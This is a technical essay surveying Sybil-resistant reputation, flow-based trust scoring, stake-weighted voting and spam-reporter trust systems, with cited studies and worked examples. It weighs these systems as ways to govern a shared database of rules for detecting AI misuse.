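*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) points out that if the operator calculates a separate flow for each account, no fake account outscores the attacker, but their combined score has no limit. Each of the thousand accounts can score 5, for a total of 5,000. To hold the total to 5, all the accounts must draw on one shared flow, so that a unit used by one is no longer available to the others. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) does this for payments between AI agents. Each payment to an unfamiliar seller reserves capacity along the path of trust that supports it. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the honest agents never had more money at risk than the attack edges could carry. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014) instead limits the damage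 from each dishonest user, but concedes that this limit is too loose to discourage anyone who can create users in bulk.

Maximum flow also lets a contributor gain rank by lowering someone else's score. Suppose the operator trusts M with 3 units and H with 1, and M trusts H with 3. H scores 4 and M scores 3. If M moves its endorsement from H to a new account that nobody else trusts, H drops to 1 and M ranks above it. Loiseau's slides list maximum flow as protecting scores but not ranks, and a simpler method, PathRank, as protecting both. PathRank scores contributors by their shortest path from the start, so anyone who depends on M for a path already ranks below M. However, it ignores how many independent parties recommend someone.

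### How many fakes per attack edge

Several defences from the 2000s applied the same idea to social networks, which record friendships but not amounts of trust. The best known are SybilGuard (2006) and its successor SybilLimit (2008). In both, an existing member and a newcomer each trace random routes along friendship links, and the member accepts the newcomer if the routes meet. In a well-connected network, the routes of two honest people soon spread everywhere and cross. Routes from a cluster of fakes can reach the honest region only through the attack edges, so few of them cross an honest member's routes.

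In a network of n honest members, SybilGuard admits on the order of √n · log n fakes per attack edge, and SybilLimit admits on the order of log n. With a million members, SybilGuard admits about a thousand times as many fakes as SybilLimit, ignoring constant factors. Tran and colleagues estimate that SybilLimit allows 10 to 30 bogus votes per attack edge in a network of that size, so an attacker with five attack edges would have 50 to 150 votes.

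Their own system, SumUp, reduces this to about one vote per attack edge by using a shared flow. But links near the vote collector can run out of capacity. If every link carries one vote, a collector with eight friends can receive only eight votes. SumUp therefore adds capacity near the collector, roughly equal to the expected number of honest voters, and gives every link further out a capacity of one. The limit of one vote can fail if an attack edge lies close to the collector. On the friendship networks of YouTube and Flickr, SumUp collected more than 90% of honest votes. Tran and colleagues also ran it on the voting records of Digg, a news site where votes decided which articles became popular. It flagged hundreds of suspicious articles, and at least half of a sample they checked by hand showed strong evidence of a Sybil attack.

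All of these systems assume that attack edges are scarce, and SybilGuard and SybilLimit also need honest members to form a single well-connected region. Real networks often don't meet these conditions. When Mohaisen, Yun and Kim measured several social networks in 2010, random walks took much longer to spread through them than the defences assumed. Li, Mittal and colleagues, who proposed another defence, SybilControl, also warned that the assumption might be too optimistic and that attackers could obtain links by social engineering. Slow spreading hurts honest people in tight communities, because their routes rarely leave the community. Prost mentions another weakness, attacks at the edge of the network, where honest members have few links and look much like fakes.

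A rule database would probably have both problems. Contributors who work on the same language or the same kind of misuse tend to know each other, as the university users in Maze did. Attack edges are scarce because making friends takes human effort, which an AI agent that writes a hundred helpful messages an hour can largely avoid.

### Trust that fades with distance

*MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) assumes that an open network cannot keep fake identities out and tries only to limit what they can gain. It changes EigenTrust's random walk so that each walk starts from the party evaluating the others and stops at each step with probability α. Trust therefore weakens with every link, and a contributor's score depends on how many of the walks reach it.

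With α = 0.4, six walks in ten continue past each contributor. Suppose 10% of all walks reach an attacker who has attached a long chain of fake accounts. The first fake gets 6%, the next 3.6%, then 2.2% and so on, and the whole chain never collects more than 15%, however long it is:

$$0.1 \times (0.6 + 0.6^2 + 0.6^3 + \dots) = 0.1 \times \frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.15$$

At α = 0.1 the same chain could collect 90%. A high α is safer, but it also limits the scores of honest contributors. When α is 0.4, at most 13% of the walks that reach a well-known company get to somebody four links further out, so a specialist known only to other specialists would score very low.

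MeritRank's second penalty applies to contributors whom nearly all walks reach through the same intermediary. Attackers often have only one link to the honest network, so the penalty lowers their scores sharply. It also lowers the score of an honest newcomer whose rules only one established company has tried. With the penalty set at one half, that newcomer loses half its score until a second company tries its rules.

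Nasrulin and colleagues tested these measures on nearly three years of posts, likes and votes from the forum of MakerDAO, which runs a cryptocurrency lending system. They simulated an attacker who was already among the ten most reputable of 2,057 users and added fake identities every week. Both measures limited the attacker's gain, and the penalty for a single intermediary distorted other users' scores less. A third measure, discounting old feedback, is meant to stop people from relying on past merit, but it increased the attacker's gain because each week's new fakes arrived with fresh ratings. An operator who wants contributors' records to expire can expect the same problem.

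### Anduin: a flow score built from payments

These methods leave largely open where the links of trust should come from. In open registries of AI agents, they come from ratings that anyone can post. Such ratings may be weak evidence of trustworthiness, as ERC-8004 (also known as EIP-8004) shows. The registry summarizes an agent's ratings as a plain average, and according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, one top rating can lift the median agent's average above 90 out of 100. Posting it costs $0.0027 on the Base blockchain, $0.0042 on BNB Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum. A long record doesn't protect an agent's average, because the registry accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. On each of the three blockchains, at least 98.7% of ratings had no evidence that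 the reviewer had dealt with the agent. The study recommends tying every rating to a proven interaction.

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, go further and drop ratings altogether. They work at Circle, the company that issues the digital dollar USDC, and they use the payments themselves as evidence of trust. (They also object that voluntary ratings are scarce, with fewer than 4,000 in total, but that figure fits Ethereum alone. The three blockchains together had about 155,300 by May 2026.)

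The payment data come from x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web service as part of the request. Between 23 March and 26 August 2026, 162,882 buyers made 66 million payments to 50,390 providers. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

Anduin represents these payments as a graph linking buyers to providers. To recommend a provider to a buyer, it follows three links: from the buyer to a provider it already pays, from that provider to another buyer who pays it (a co-user), and from the co-user to another provider (the candidate).

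The system has three ways of scoring a candidate. Suppose the buyer has spent $4 at a known provider. One co-user has spent $8 there and $8 at the candidate, and another has spent $1 at each.

*Maximum flow* gives the candidate a score of 4, since everything has to pass through the buyer's own $4. This is safe but crude, because many candidates reach the ceiling and tie. *Summed flow* lets each co-user draw on the buyer's $4 separately. In symbols, with w(x, y) for what x has paid y, the score that buyer b gives candidate p′ is

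$$\sum_{b'} \min\Big(\sum_{p}\min\big(w(b,p),\,w(b',p)\big),\; w(b',p')\Big)$$

where p runs over the buyer's known providers and b′ over the co-users. The first co-user adds 4 and the second adds 1, for a score of 5. *Amplified flow* multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of co-users who have paid both the known provider and the candidate, here two, and lets them share the resulting 8. The first co-user can carry all of it, so the candidate scores 8.

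### What an attacker must spend

The attacker in this model wants to promote a provider it owns. It can create any number of buyers and providers and move money among them, losing only a transaction fee, which Ramji and colleagues set at $0.017. It loses any money it pays to anyone else. The researchers' key assumption is that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses.

A fake buyer can therefore become a co-user only by paying real money to a real provider. Those payments form a cut, like the two attack edges earlier, and all trust in the attacker's provider has to cross it. If the attacker spends m dollars at the buyer's known providers, the attacker's own provider can score at most m under any of the three methods, however many fake buyers the money is divided among.

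For the test, Ramji and colleagues computed scores from the 90 days up to 21 June, then checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the following month. Only 813 of 136,646 buyers came back and chose a new provider that at least two buyers had already used. These 813 buyers had an average of 381 candidate providers each. The methods compared included ranking providers by usage (how many buyers each has) and by collaborative filtering, the method behind "customers also bought" lists, which counts how many of a provider's buyers have used another provider in common with the buyer in question.

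| Ranking method | Buyers whose next provider it put first | Cost of first place with all 813 buyers | Cost of a top-five place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | $7,350 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $138 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $2,420 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $1,420 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,661 |

The 813 buyers had spent $41,331 between them. An attacker would have to spend 20% of that to reach first place under amplified flow, compared with 0.9% under collaborative filtering. With a different weighting, which dampens large payments, amplified flow put the right provider first for 23.6% of buyers, far better than usage but hardly better than collaborative filtering. Under the weighting used for the attack costs, it is slightly worse than collaborative filtering. Anduin makes manipulation about 23 times as expensive as collaborative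 filtering does, at roughly the same accuracy. Usage looks expensive to attack only at the very top. An attacker would need 12.8 million payments to overtake the most popular provider, but a place in the top ten costs $848.

An attacker with modest aims pays much less. A top-five place under amplified flow costs 4% of the buyers' spending, and first place with the largest buyer costs $291, or 2.3% of what that buyer spends. These are small sums for anyone who expects to profit from the result. The accuracy figures are also based on what buyers did next, which is weak evidence of quality because an agent can easily pay a cent for a bad service.

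### If one known provider is dishonest

The defense depends mostly on the assumption that the providers a buyer already knows are honest. Suppose an attacker secretly owns a provider at which the buyer once spent $5. The attacker opens 100 accounts, and each pays $5 to that provider and $5 to the one the attacker wants to promote. The attacker receives both payments and reuses the money for the next account. Amplified flow multiplies the buyer's $5 by the 100 co-users, giving the promoted provider a score of 500. If the known provider were honest, this would cost the attacker $500. Instead, the attacker pays 200 transaction fees, about $3.40 in total, plus a little more to move the money between accounts.

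Summed flow fails in the same way, since each fake account adds another 5, so one dishonest provider can break both of the methods that predict well. Maximum flow is more resistant because the trust that passes through a dishonest provider can't exceed what the buyer spent there.

An attacker may have little trouble getting onto a buyer's list of known providers. When a typical payment is one cent, they can offer a cheap, useful service, do the job properly and wait. The proof also assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the provider being promoted, on the grounds that such a payment would reflect genuine service. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an attacker who is already on the buyer's list and has been paid by honest buyers.

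### What could replace payment in a rule database

In a typical rule database, contributors don't buy anything from each other, so nothing corresponds directly to a payment. Downloads and approvals can't substitute for payments because a fake subscriber can download or praise a rule for free. Links built on these actions would be about as trustworthy as ERC-8004 ratings.

A better link is a rule that a trusted party has confirmed in its own traffic. An AI developer could run a new rule silently for a week, check a sample of the conversations it flags, and extend trust to the contributor if the rule catches real misuse and few harmless requests. To earn that link, the attacker must hand over a detection rule that works. This takes effort, and someone who sells jailbreaks would have to give one up. (A deposit is another way to make influence costly, and some voting systems rely on it.)

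Even this can be faked to some extent. An attacker could invent a jailbreak, send it to the developer from fifty throwaway accounts, and then submit the rule that catches it. The developer should therefore give little weight to misuse from new accounts, and none to the number of hits. Counting the separate days on which a rule catches misuse may work better. When Ramji and colleagues weighted links by the number of separate days on which a buyer had paid a provider, amplified flow put the right provider first for 25.5% of buyers, its best result. They could not put a price on forging such a link, because the attacker has to wait as well as pay fees. Likewise, misuse on thirty different days is harder to stage than three hundred attempts in an afternoon.

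The developer cannot test everyone's rules, so it will also want to rely on what other subscribers have confirmed, which requires records that nobody can forge. Nasrulin, Chotkan and Pouwelse (2023), in *Sustainable Cooperation in Peer-To-Peer Networks*, used signed receipts in a file-sharing network with 27,259 users. The peer that received help signs a receipt stating who helped it and how much, and everyone else calculates MeritRank scores from the receipts they have collected. A subscriber could sign the same kind of receipt for a rule that worked. The signature proves who issued the receipt but not that the rule caught anything, so the developer should count a receipt only as far as it has reason to trust the signer. The simplest reason would be that the signer's earlier receipts agreed with the developer's own tests. As in the file-sharing network, good work by two honest parties goes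 unnoticed if neither is linked to the scorer.

The operator must also decide what a unit of trust permits, and could borrow from AgentValve, where positive or neutral feedback on a payment frees the capacity that the payment reserved and negative feedback destroys it. In a rule database, one unit could allow one rule to go live before manual review. The attacker with attack edges of 2 and 3 could then have at most five unreviewed rules running at once, and each bad rule the operator caught would permanently lower that limit. However, rules that let misuse through unnoticed would not lower it.

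Destroying capacity makes bad-mouthing possible, because false complaints would use up the trust between honest contributors. Zhang and colleagues limit this for payments in two ways. An attacker's complaints can affect the honest network only after the attacker has paid honest sellers, and no path of trust may exceed a fixed number of links. If the maximum is four, each dollar the attacker pays can destroy at most three dollars of trust between honest agents. A rule database could also cap path length, but it would again need a substitute for payment, such as requiring complainants to contribute sound rules of their own.

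### One block list from many viewpoints

Anduin gives each buyer its own ranking, which suits buyers who make their own choices. A common block list, however, needs one answer for everybody. By Cheng and Friedman's theorem, a formula that treats all contributors alike cannot provide that answer and also resist fake identities, so the operator has to base the list on somebody's viewpoint.

If that viewpoint is the operator's, everyone gets the same list and suffers if the operator has trusted the wrong party. Tran and colleagues describe this choice of viewpoint for votes, and note that a single global ranking is only as good as the selection of trusted collectors.

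Separate lists confine the damage, as separate pre-trusted sets would, but they bring back part of the problem the database was meant to solve. A jailbreak that one company blocks would still work at another that has no path to the contributor who found it. Newcomers would be worst off, because a buyer with no purchases gets no recommendations from Anduin. Ramji and colleagues suggest starting with a curated list, which means relying on someone else's viewpoint.

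A compromise would be to put a rule on the common list once it scores well from several developers' viewpoints, say three of five, and let each subscriber decide on the other rules. One corrupted viewpoint could then neither admit a rule nor keep it out by itself. This still assumes an honest majority, but only among five named companies that compete with each other. Those companies would also have to share data they may prefer to keep private. Anyone can read payments on a public blockchain, but the record of which rules fired in a company's traffic reveals what its customers are trying to do.

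## Stake-weighted voting: token-curated lists and the UMA disputes

A database could also let its users vote on which rules go on a common block list, and weight each vote by the money the voter stakes instead of counting every account equally. An attacker who opens a thousand free accounts then gains no voting power, because the new accounts don't add any money. Blockchain projects have run such votes for years, sometimes with millions of dollars depending on the result.

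### How a token-curated registry works

A token-curated registry is a list whose contents are decided by a vote among holders of a digital token. Goldin's *Token-Curated Registries 1.0* explains the idea with a list of good colleges, but the same procedure would work for misuse-detection rules.

A contributor submits a rule with a deposit of, say, 100 tokens. For a fixed period, any token holder can challenge the rule by depositing another 100. If nobody does, the rule joins the list. The deposit stays locked while the rule is listed, and token holders can still challenge the rule later.

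A challenge starts a vote in which each token counts as one vote. Voters submit sealed votes and reveal them only after voting closes, so they can't copy one another. Either the contributor or the challenger then loses the 100 tokens. The winner gets a fixed share of them, and the voters in the majority divide the rest in proportion to their holdings.

The winner's share of the loser's deposit determines how confident a challenger needs to be. If that share is d, a challenge is profitable on average only when the chance of winning is above 1/(1 + d). At d = 0.5 the threshold is two-thirds, so a subscriber who thinks a rule is 60% likely to be voted out has no financial reason to challenge it.

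Voters in the minority lose nothing in Goldin's design, and Goldin worries that some will therefore flip a coin instead of studying the question. Random votes roughly cancel out, so a few careful voters can still tip the result. Careless voters do more harm if they all choose the same answer, which they might well do in a rule database where nine rules in ten are sound and approving everything is usually right. Other systems take stake from minority voters. This discourages guessing, but it also punishes honest voters who are right when the majority is wrong.

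Token holders are supposed to vote honestly mainly to protect the price of their tokens. Contributors have to buy tokens for their deposits, and they will do so only if people value the list, so holders who admit bad entries reduce the value of their own tokens. It is unclear whether this incentive is enough. *Reputable List Curation from Decentralized Voting* (Crites, Maller and colleagues, 2020) found that existing registries lacked strong or provable security.

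### Why splitting a stake gains nothing

Someone with 100 tokens has 100 votes, whether they keep the tokens in one account or split them among a hundred. The operator therefore doesn't need to know who is behind any account.

The price of this simplicity is that rich holders dominate. An operator might try to limit them by counting the square root of each holding. A holder with 10,000 tokens would then have 100 votes and one with 100 tokens would have 10, so a hundred times the money would buy only ten times the influence. But the smaller holder can split the 100 tokens among a hundred names, each with √1 = 1 vote, and get 100 votes instead of 10. In general, n names sharing T tokens equally have

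$$n\sqrt{T/n} = \sqrt{nT}$$

votes, which grows without limit if the tokens are divisible. Square-root voting therefore works only if somebody checks identities. Any other formula that gives large holders less than proportional weight has the same problem, and one that gives them more rewards small holders for pooling their tokens under one name. Only proportional weight makes the number of names irrelevant.

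It offers no protection against collusion, however. Thirty colluding holders have exactly as many votes as one person who owns all their tokens.

### How much stake is enough

A stake-weighted vote gives the right answer if honest voters hold most of the stake used to vote, which can be far less than half of all stake. Suppose holders have staked 10 million tokens and vote with 20% of them. A majority is then just over 1 million tokens, a tenth of the total. If all 2 million of the tokens voted are honest, an attacker needs just over 2 million of its own to outvote them. If the rules require 65% of the votes cast, the attacker needs about 3.7 million, still well under half of the stake. Goldin calls passive holding an important open question for this reason.

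The stake must also be worth more than the wrong decision. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, turn this into a formula. If an attacker can gain at most π from a wrong result and needs a fraction α of the votes to force it, voters must put at risk a total stake of at least

$$r = \frac{\pi}{\alpha}$$

With a 65% threshold, a decision worth $6.5 million to an attacker needs a total stake of $10 million, so that the attacker would have to risk $6.5 million to gain the same amount. This deters the attacker only if somebody can later recognize the wrong decision and take the stake away.

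One stake often backs many votes at once, so it may be too small to secure all of them together. Suppose a voter with a $1 million stake votes on two decisions, each of which needs $600,000 at stake to deter corruption. The stake is enough for either decision alone, but the two together need $1.2 million. Participants in a rule database might vote on fifty rules in a week, so its operators would have to compare each voter's stake with the combined value of all the rules it backs.

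Voters also need a reason to spend time on the evidence. Liu and colleagues simulated how large a reward a vote would need if checking the facts cost each voter an average of $1, or about five minutes of work. A total of about $120 was enough for 99% of the cases that had enough stake behind them. At $4 per voter, the total was about $480. The sums are low because a few large holders can often supply all the stake that a case needs.

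### Bribing the voters

In *The P + epsilon Attack* (January 2015), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described a way to corrupt such a vote for free. He credits the attack to Andrew Miller.

Suppose 999 people each cast one vote on whether a rule is sound, and everyone in the majority earns $10. The rule is bad, so if voters expect one another to be truthful, each earns $10 by voting "bad". An attacker then promises $11 to everyone who votes "sound", payable only if "bad" wins.

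| | You vote "bad" | You vote "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote "bad" | $10 | $11 |
| Most others vote "sound" | $0 | $10 |

Voting "sound" pays more in both rows, so a voter who cares only about money will choose it even if convinced that the attack will fail. If enough voters do this, "sound" wins and the attacker owes nothing. The attacker still needs to show that it could pay up to $5,489, because at most 499 people can vote "sound" and lose.

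Buterin considers three defenses. In one, voters in the next round decide who earned a reward in this one, so an attacker would have to corrupt every later round too. But an attacker who actually pays for one distant round gives voters in all the earlier rounds a reason to cooperate with the attack. In another, honest voters agree to split 51 to 49, so that the true answer narrowly wins and the minority collects the bribe. This fails because each voter does better by joining the minority, which soon becomes the majority.

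The defense he finds more useful is a large deposit that minority voters lose when the vote is close. If each of the 999 voters stands to lose $1,000, the bribe must exceed $1,010, and the attacker must be able to show more than $500,000. The attack still works in theory, but fewer people can afford it. (By contrast, the minority voters in Goldin's registry lose nothing, so a bribe only has to beat their share of one forfeited deposit.)

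Buterin also admits that altruism might protect these votes in practice, as it may protect Bitcoin, which has a similar weakness. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that even the basic vote may be somewhat resistant to bribery, though the added defenses are probably better. An attacker may also face competing bribes, since anyone the wrong result would harm can offer one for the right result.

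In 2018 Kleros, a project that pays jurors to settle disputes on a blockchain, ran a small live test of a list that was supposed to contain only pictures of the "doge" dog, with mixed results. Anyone who got a cat onto the list could claim two ether (Ethereum's currency) and a collectible digital cat. One user, Tristan Roberts, offered jurors 0.3 ether to accept a cat but told CoinDesk (2018) that continued bribery would cost more than the prize. At least one cat apparently got through anyway. About 70% of all votes were for "not doge", according to Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3*, so a juror might have profited by always voting that way. Because the prize was so small, the test is weak evidence about larger attacks.

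Bribers can now use programs that release payment automatically, so voters don't have to trust the briber to pay. Soóki-Tóth and Seres (2025) study programs of this kind that pay the people who validate Ethereum transactions to break the rules.

### The Ukraine question on Polymarket

Polymarket is a prediction market, where users bet on events by buying shares that pay $1 if they are right and nothing if they are wrong. It relies on UMA, a separate blockchain system, to establish what happened. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750. The answer stands unless somebody disputes it and posts an equal bond. A first dispute can restart the question, and another can send it to a vote by people who have staked UMA's token.

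Disputes are rare. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 among 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. Most votes also deal with a simple mistake. In 54% of the 3,323 votes that Liu and colleagues collected, voters decided that somebody had proposed an answer too early.

In March 2025 this system gave a clearly wrong answer to the question of whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Trading on the question had reached about $7 million. No qualifying agreement existed when someone proposed "yes". Another user challenged the proposal, but the token holders upheld it. A large holder had cast a substantial number of the "yes" votes, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against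 its users' expectations but refused refunds. A "yes" share cost about 9 cents the day before it reached $1, so someone who bought at the lower price got back about eleven times the investment.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, found that UMA's five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and the top 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass any answer. An honest majority of stake in UMA can therefore depend on about a dozen parties, or fewer if one person owns several of these wallets.

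A large holder can also sway voters it does not control. UMA pays voters for agreeing with the majority, so they may be afraid to vote for the truth once a large holder visibly backs the wrong answer. *SoK* cites the Ukraine vote as an example. Sealed ballots help only if large holders don't reveal how they plan to vote.

UMA's designers meant corrupting a vote to cost more than it could earn. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes that cost as the price of a supermajority of the tokens. Liu and colleagues examined 3,029 challenged markets and found 24 in which the possible gain exceeded the stake needed to control the vote. That is fewer than 1%, but an attacker can choose which market to attack. UMA also has no independent way to punish a corrupt majority, because whatever the majority decides counts as the truth. The tokens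 might lose value after a scandal, but honest holders would share that loss, and a lower price would make the next attack cheaper.

UMA also has a "managed" version of the system, which, according to Nechepurenko, can restrict who may propose answers. Restricting proposers should reduce premature proposals like the Ukraine answer, but it does not change who votes on disputed questions.

More recent disputes have often been about what a question means. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* that a $345 million market on peace with Iran was stuck in June 2026 because traders disagreed over whether an interim agreement qualified as a "permanent" peace. Other disputes were over whether Volodymyr Zelensky had worn a suit, and whether a company's bitcoin sale counted if it happened before the deadline but became public afterwards. In *Prediction markets are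 unreliable truth machines*, Vigna (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of determining the truth can be manipulated.

Liu and colleagues propose a second level of review above the token vote. Voters' stakes would stay locked for a while after the vote, and anyone could post a bond to have a trusted authority review the result. If the authority decided the result was wrong, it would take the stakes of voters who supported the wrong answer and compensate users who lost money. Liu and colleagues concede that this doesn't work for ambiguous questions, where no answer is clearly wrong.

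### Deposits and reputation in threat intelligence sharing

Security companies already exchange threat intelligence, such as the addresses attackers use and the patterns that identify their software. A false report can make a subscriber's defenses block legitimate traffic, much as a bad misuse-detection rule would. *Challenges and Opportunities of Blockchain for Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing* (Dunnett, Pal and Jadidi, 2022) reviews several proposals for using deposits or reputation scores to prevent false reports.

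In BLOCIS, a contributor attaches a deposit to each report, and a program takes the deposit and the contributor's reputation into account when assessing the report. If the program classifies the report as false, the contributor loses the deposit. In a simulation, malicious contributors lost both money and reputation over time. But Dunnett and colleagues warn that reviewers who receive part of the forfeited deposits have a reason to reject honest reports. They also note that no method identifies false reports with certainty, so some honest contributors will lose their deposits.

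*A Reputation-based Approach using Consortium Blockchain for Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing* (Zhang and Miao, 2021) describes a system that uses reputation without deposits. Each member of a closed group has a score from 1 to 100. One member, the leader, circulates a report, and the others send their own detections to a supervisor, whom the system picks at random on the basis of reputation. The supervisor estimates the probability that the report is valid. The group accepts the report if the estimate is high enough and more than 51% of the members confirm it. Members whose findings match gain points, and the system stops trusting anyone whose score falls below a threshold.

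Zhang and Miao state that this "proof of reputation" works as long as fewer than half of the group's members are dishonest, compared with fewer than a third for standard Byzantine agreement. Their proof assumes that the supervisor judges correctly whenever most members are honest. The probability estimate also assumes that the members' findings are independent, which would be wrong if several of them used the same detection software.

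The penalty is also weakest against a patient attacker, who can build up a good record and then lose almost no points for submitting a harmful report. A member who makes a wrong report loses a fixed weight multiplied by the share of its reports that have been wrong so far. If the weight is 10, a member with 99 correct reports and one wrong one loses 10 × 1/100 = 0.1 points, while a newcomer with one correct report and one wrong one loses 5.

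Neither Zhang and Miao's system nor BLOCIS has been tested with real contributors. Zhang and Miao ran theirs on a single computer and mostly measured its speed, and the BLOCIS results come from a test environment. UMA and Kleros provide better evidence of how people behave when they can profit from a wrong decision, although their voters judged news events and dog pictures rather than detection rules.

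### Stakes for misuse rules

Token voting suits a rule database poorly, partly because most voters could not see the evidence. Only companies with traffic can measure a misuse rule's false positives, whereas anyone can look up whether Ukraine has signed a deal. Publishing the rule so that every token holder could test it would also help attackers evade it. Most voters would therefore have to guess or vote with the largest holder.

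Deciding how much stake is enough would also be hard. In a prediction market, the money bet on a question limits what an attacker can gain. A bad misuse rule could be worth a few thousand dollars to someone who sells jailbreaks and far more to a competitor. Suppose a bad rule annoys so many customers that a company with $50 billion in annual revenue loses 0.1% of it, or $50 million, to a rival. With a 65% threshold, voters would have to stake about $77 million in total to make that attack unprofitable. If the rule lets through instructions for a nerve agent, the harm can't be measured in money, and an attacker who wants those instructions may not care about losing a deposit.

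The contributors' wealth differs too much for a single stake size to work. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so losing a $1 million stake would barely affect it. An independent researcher who has found a serious jailbreak could not post that much. If votes were proportional to stake, a few AI developers would hold nearly all of them, and if some of these developers own shares in others, their votes would not represent separate interests. The operator could ask large companies for larger deposits, but it would then have to know which company is behind each account. As with square-root voting, this would require the identity check that stakes were supposed to replace.

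When AI agents take part, a stake protects the database only if a person or company that can be held accountable posts it. Losing tokens would not reliably change an agent's behavior, but losing money gives the person or company a reason to supervise the agent or switch it off. Agents would make voting cheaper, since Liu and colleagues put the cost of an AI-assisted check at about 20 cents. But if the holders of most tokens delegated their votes to the same model, its mistakes would decide the result.

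Deposits could still be useful without token voting if the operator's staff decided who loses them. Suppose each submission requires a $200 deposit, which the operator returns if the staff accept the rule. If the staff wrongly reject 5% of sound rules, an honest contributor loses an average of $10 per submission. If they reject 95% of junk rules, someone who floods the database with junk loses an average of $190 per submission. A university or charity could post the deposit for researchers who can't afford it. The staff should not earn more when they reject more rules. The operator could also require a similar deposit with each complaint about false positives, to discourage bad-mouthing. But $200 would not deter a large company that wanted a competitor's rule removed.

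## Cloudmark: scoring the people who report spam

A database can also make contributors earn influence without asking them for money. Vipul's Razor, an early spam filter, worked much like a shared rule database, since users reported messages and the filter blocked them for everyone. Vipul Ved Prakash, who created it, recalls in Haskins' *Interview with Vipul Ved Prakash* (2005) that he was already interested in reputation networks and saw spam as the perfect test for one.

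Razor reduced each reported message to one or more signatures, short codes calculated from its text, and stored them in a central catalogue. When new mail arrived, the recipient's software checked its signatures against the catalogue and filtered out any match. In December 2001, a reader who worked at an internet provider in Ottawa wrote in Slashdot's *Distributed Spam Detection* that Razor had flagged no valid messages in two weeks.

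### Why open reporting failed

In the first version, one report from anyone seems to have been enough to list a message. McAdams (2002), a network administrator, explained how easy this was to abuse. Razor's manual described how to set up a decoy address that automatically reported everything it received. If someone subscribed such an address to Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws, every post would enter the catalogue as spam. Other subscribers would see a post only if it reached them before the decoy reported it.

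McAdams suggested requiring several reports, but Oates (2002), a new user who had studied trust systems, noted that one person could pose as 1,000 people and block anything. According to the documentation for the second version of Vipul's Razor, bad reports had occasionally blocked legitimate bulk mail. After somebody reported a mailing list for users of the PostgreSQL database, Khera (2003) wrote that some bad reports were deliberate.

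### The Truth Evaluation System

The second version required reporters to register and let users object to a listing, or "revoke" it. It also introduced the Truth Evaluation System, or TeS, to decide whose reports counted. Prakash developed this version at Cloudmark, which he had co-founded in 2001.

As Prakash explained to Haskins, TeS gave each signature a confidence value from −100 (legitimate) to 100 (spam). Reports from trusted users raised the value and revocations lowered it. Once the value crossed a threshold, the signature went into the catalogue. In Prakash's patent application *Spam Identification System* (2009), the operator may ignore a report from a little-trusted user and may remove a signature if enough users object to it.

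Reporters earned trust by agreeing with people who already had it. When trusted reporters reached a statistical consensus on a message, TeS gave one trust point to a few of those who had agreed and took one or more points from those who had disagreed. The pre-trusted set consisted of Prakash, some early users and Cloudmark staff. Newcomers who kept agreeing with them became trusted and helped select later trusted reporters.

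O'Donnell and Prakash write in *Applying Collaborative Anti-Spam Techniques to the Anti-Virus Problem* that Cloudmark rewarded people who identified spam correctly and "in a timely manner". The tenth correct report adds little if the filter is already blocking the message. When a report was wrong, trusted users could quickly get the message unblocked, and the original reporter lost a lot of trust. Razor's FAQ therefore warned users that reporting a popular mailing list would hurt their rating.

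Cloudmark kept the details of TeS secret. A user called Rob (2002) objected that researchers had already designed open trust systems that could resist abuse, and that letting each user have their own opinion of a reporter would be safer than using one global score. Jordan R. (2002), who helped run the service, replied that people were trying to game TeS every day and that it was working "extremely well" against them, but outsiders could not check this claim.

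### A published version

*Trusting Spam Reporters* (Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor, 2009) describes a similar system in full. Each reporter has a trust score t between 0 and 1, and newcomers start at 0. A reporter who is among the first to identify a spam message gains trust, at most once a day. One who calls a message harmless after the community has identified it as spam loses trust:

$$t \to t + \alpha(1-t) \quad \text{(reward)}, \qquad t \to t - \beta t \quad \text{(penalty)}$$

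With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, reporters gain trust slowly and lose it quickly. A newcomer's score rises to 0.1 after one reward and 0.19 after two, and takes 22 rewards to reach 0.9. One penalty then reduces it to 0.09. The filter adds up the scores of everyone who reported a message as spam, ignoring reporters below a minimum level of trust, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

Zheleva and colleagues tested the method on 30 days of reports to a large email provider. They assembled 34,803 trusted reporters, fewer than 1% of the provider's accounts. On an average day, 43.8% of the spam signatures that had got past the provider's existing filter were reported by at least one trusted reporter. Requiring more than one trusted report reduced coverage significantly, because most people reported only occasionally. For about a third of signatures, the trusted reporters' average report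 came at least a day before everyone else's, and it came later for only 6%. But this was an offline test on old data, so nobody could try to game the method.

### Cloudmark's figures, and what became of it

Cloudmark's own figures are about twenty years old. Jordan R. reported more than 100,000 users in 2002, and by 2005 Prakash claimed over a million reporters. He gave an accuracy of about 90% for the free version of Razor and at least 98% for Cloudmark's commercial products, "with very few false positives", but did not define accuracy. O'Donnell and Prakash report that the community could identify new spam within minutes. They also used the system to catch viruses sent by email, and found that ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, lacked 80% of the new virus signatures when Cloudmark's users identified them.

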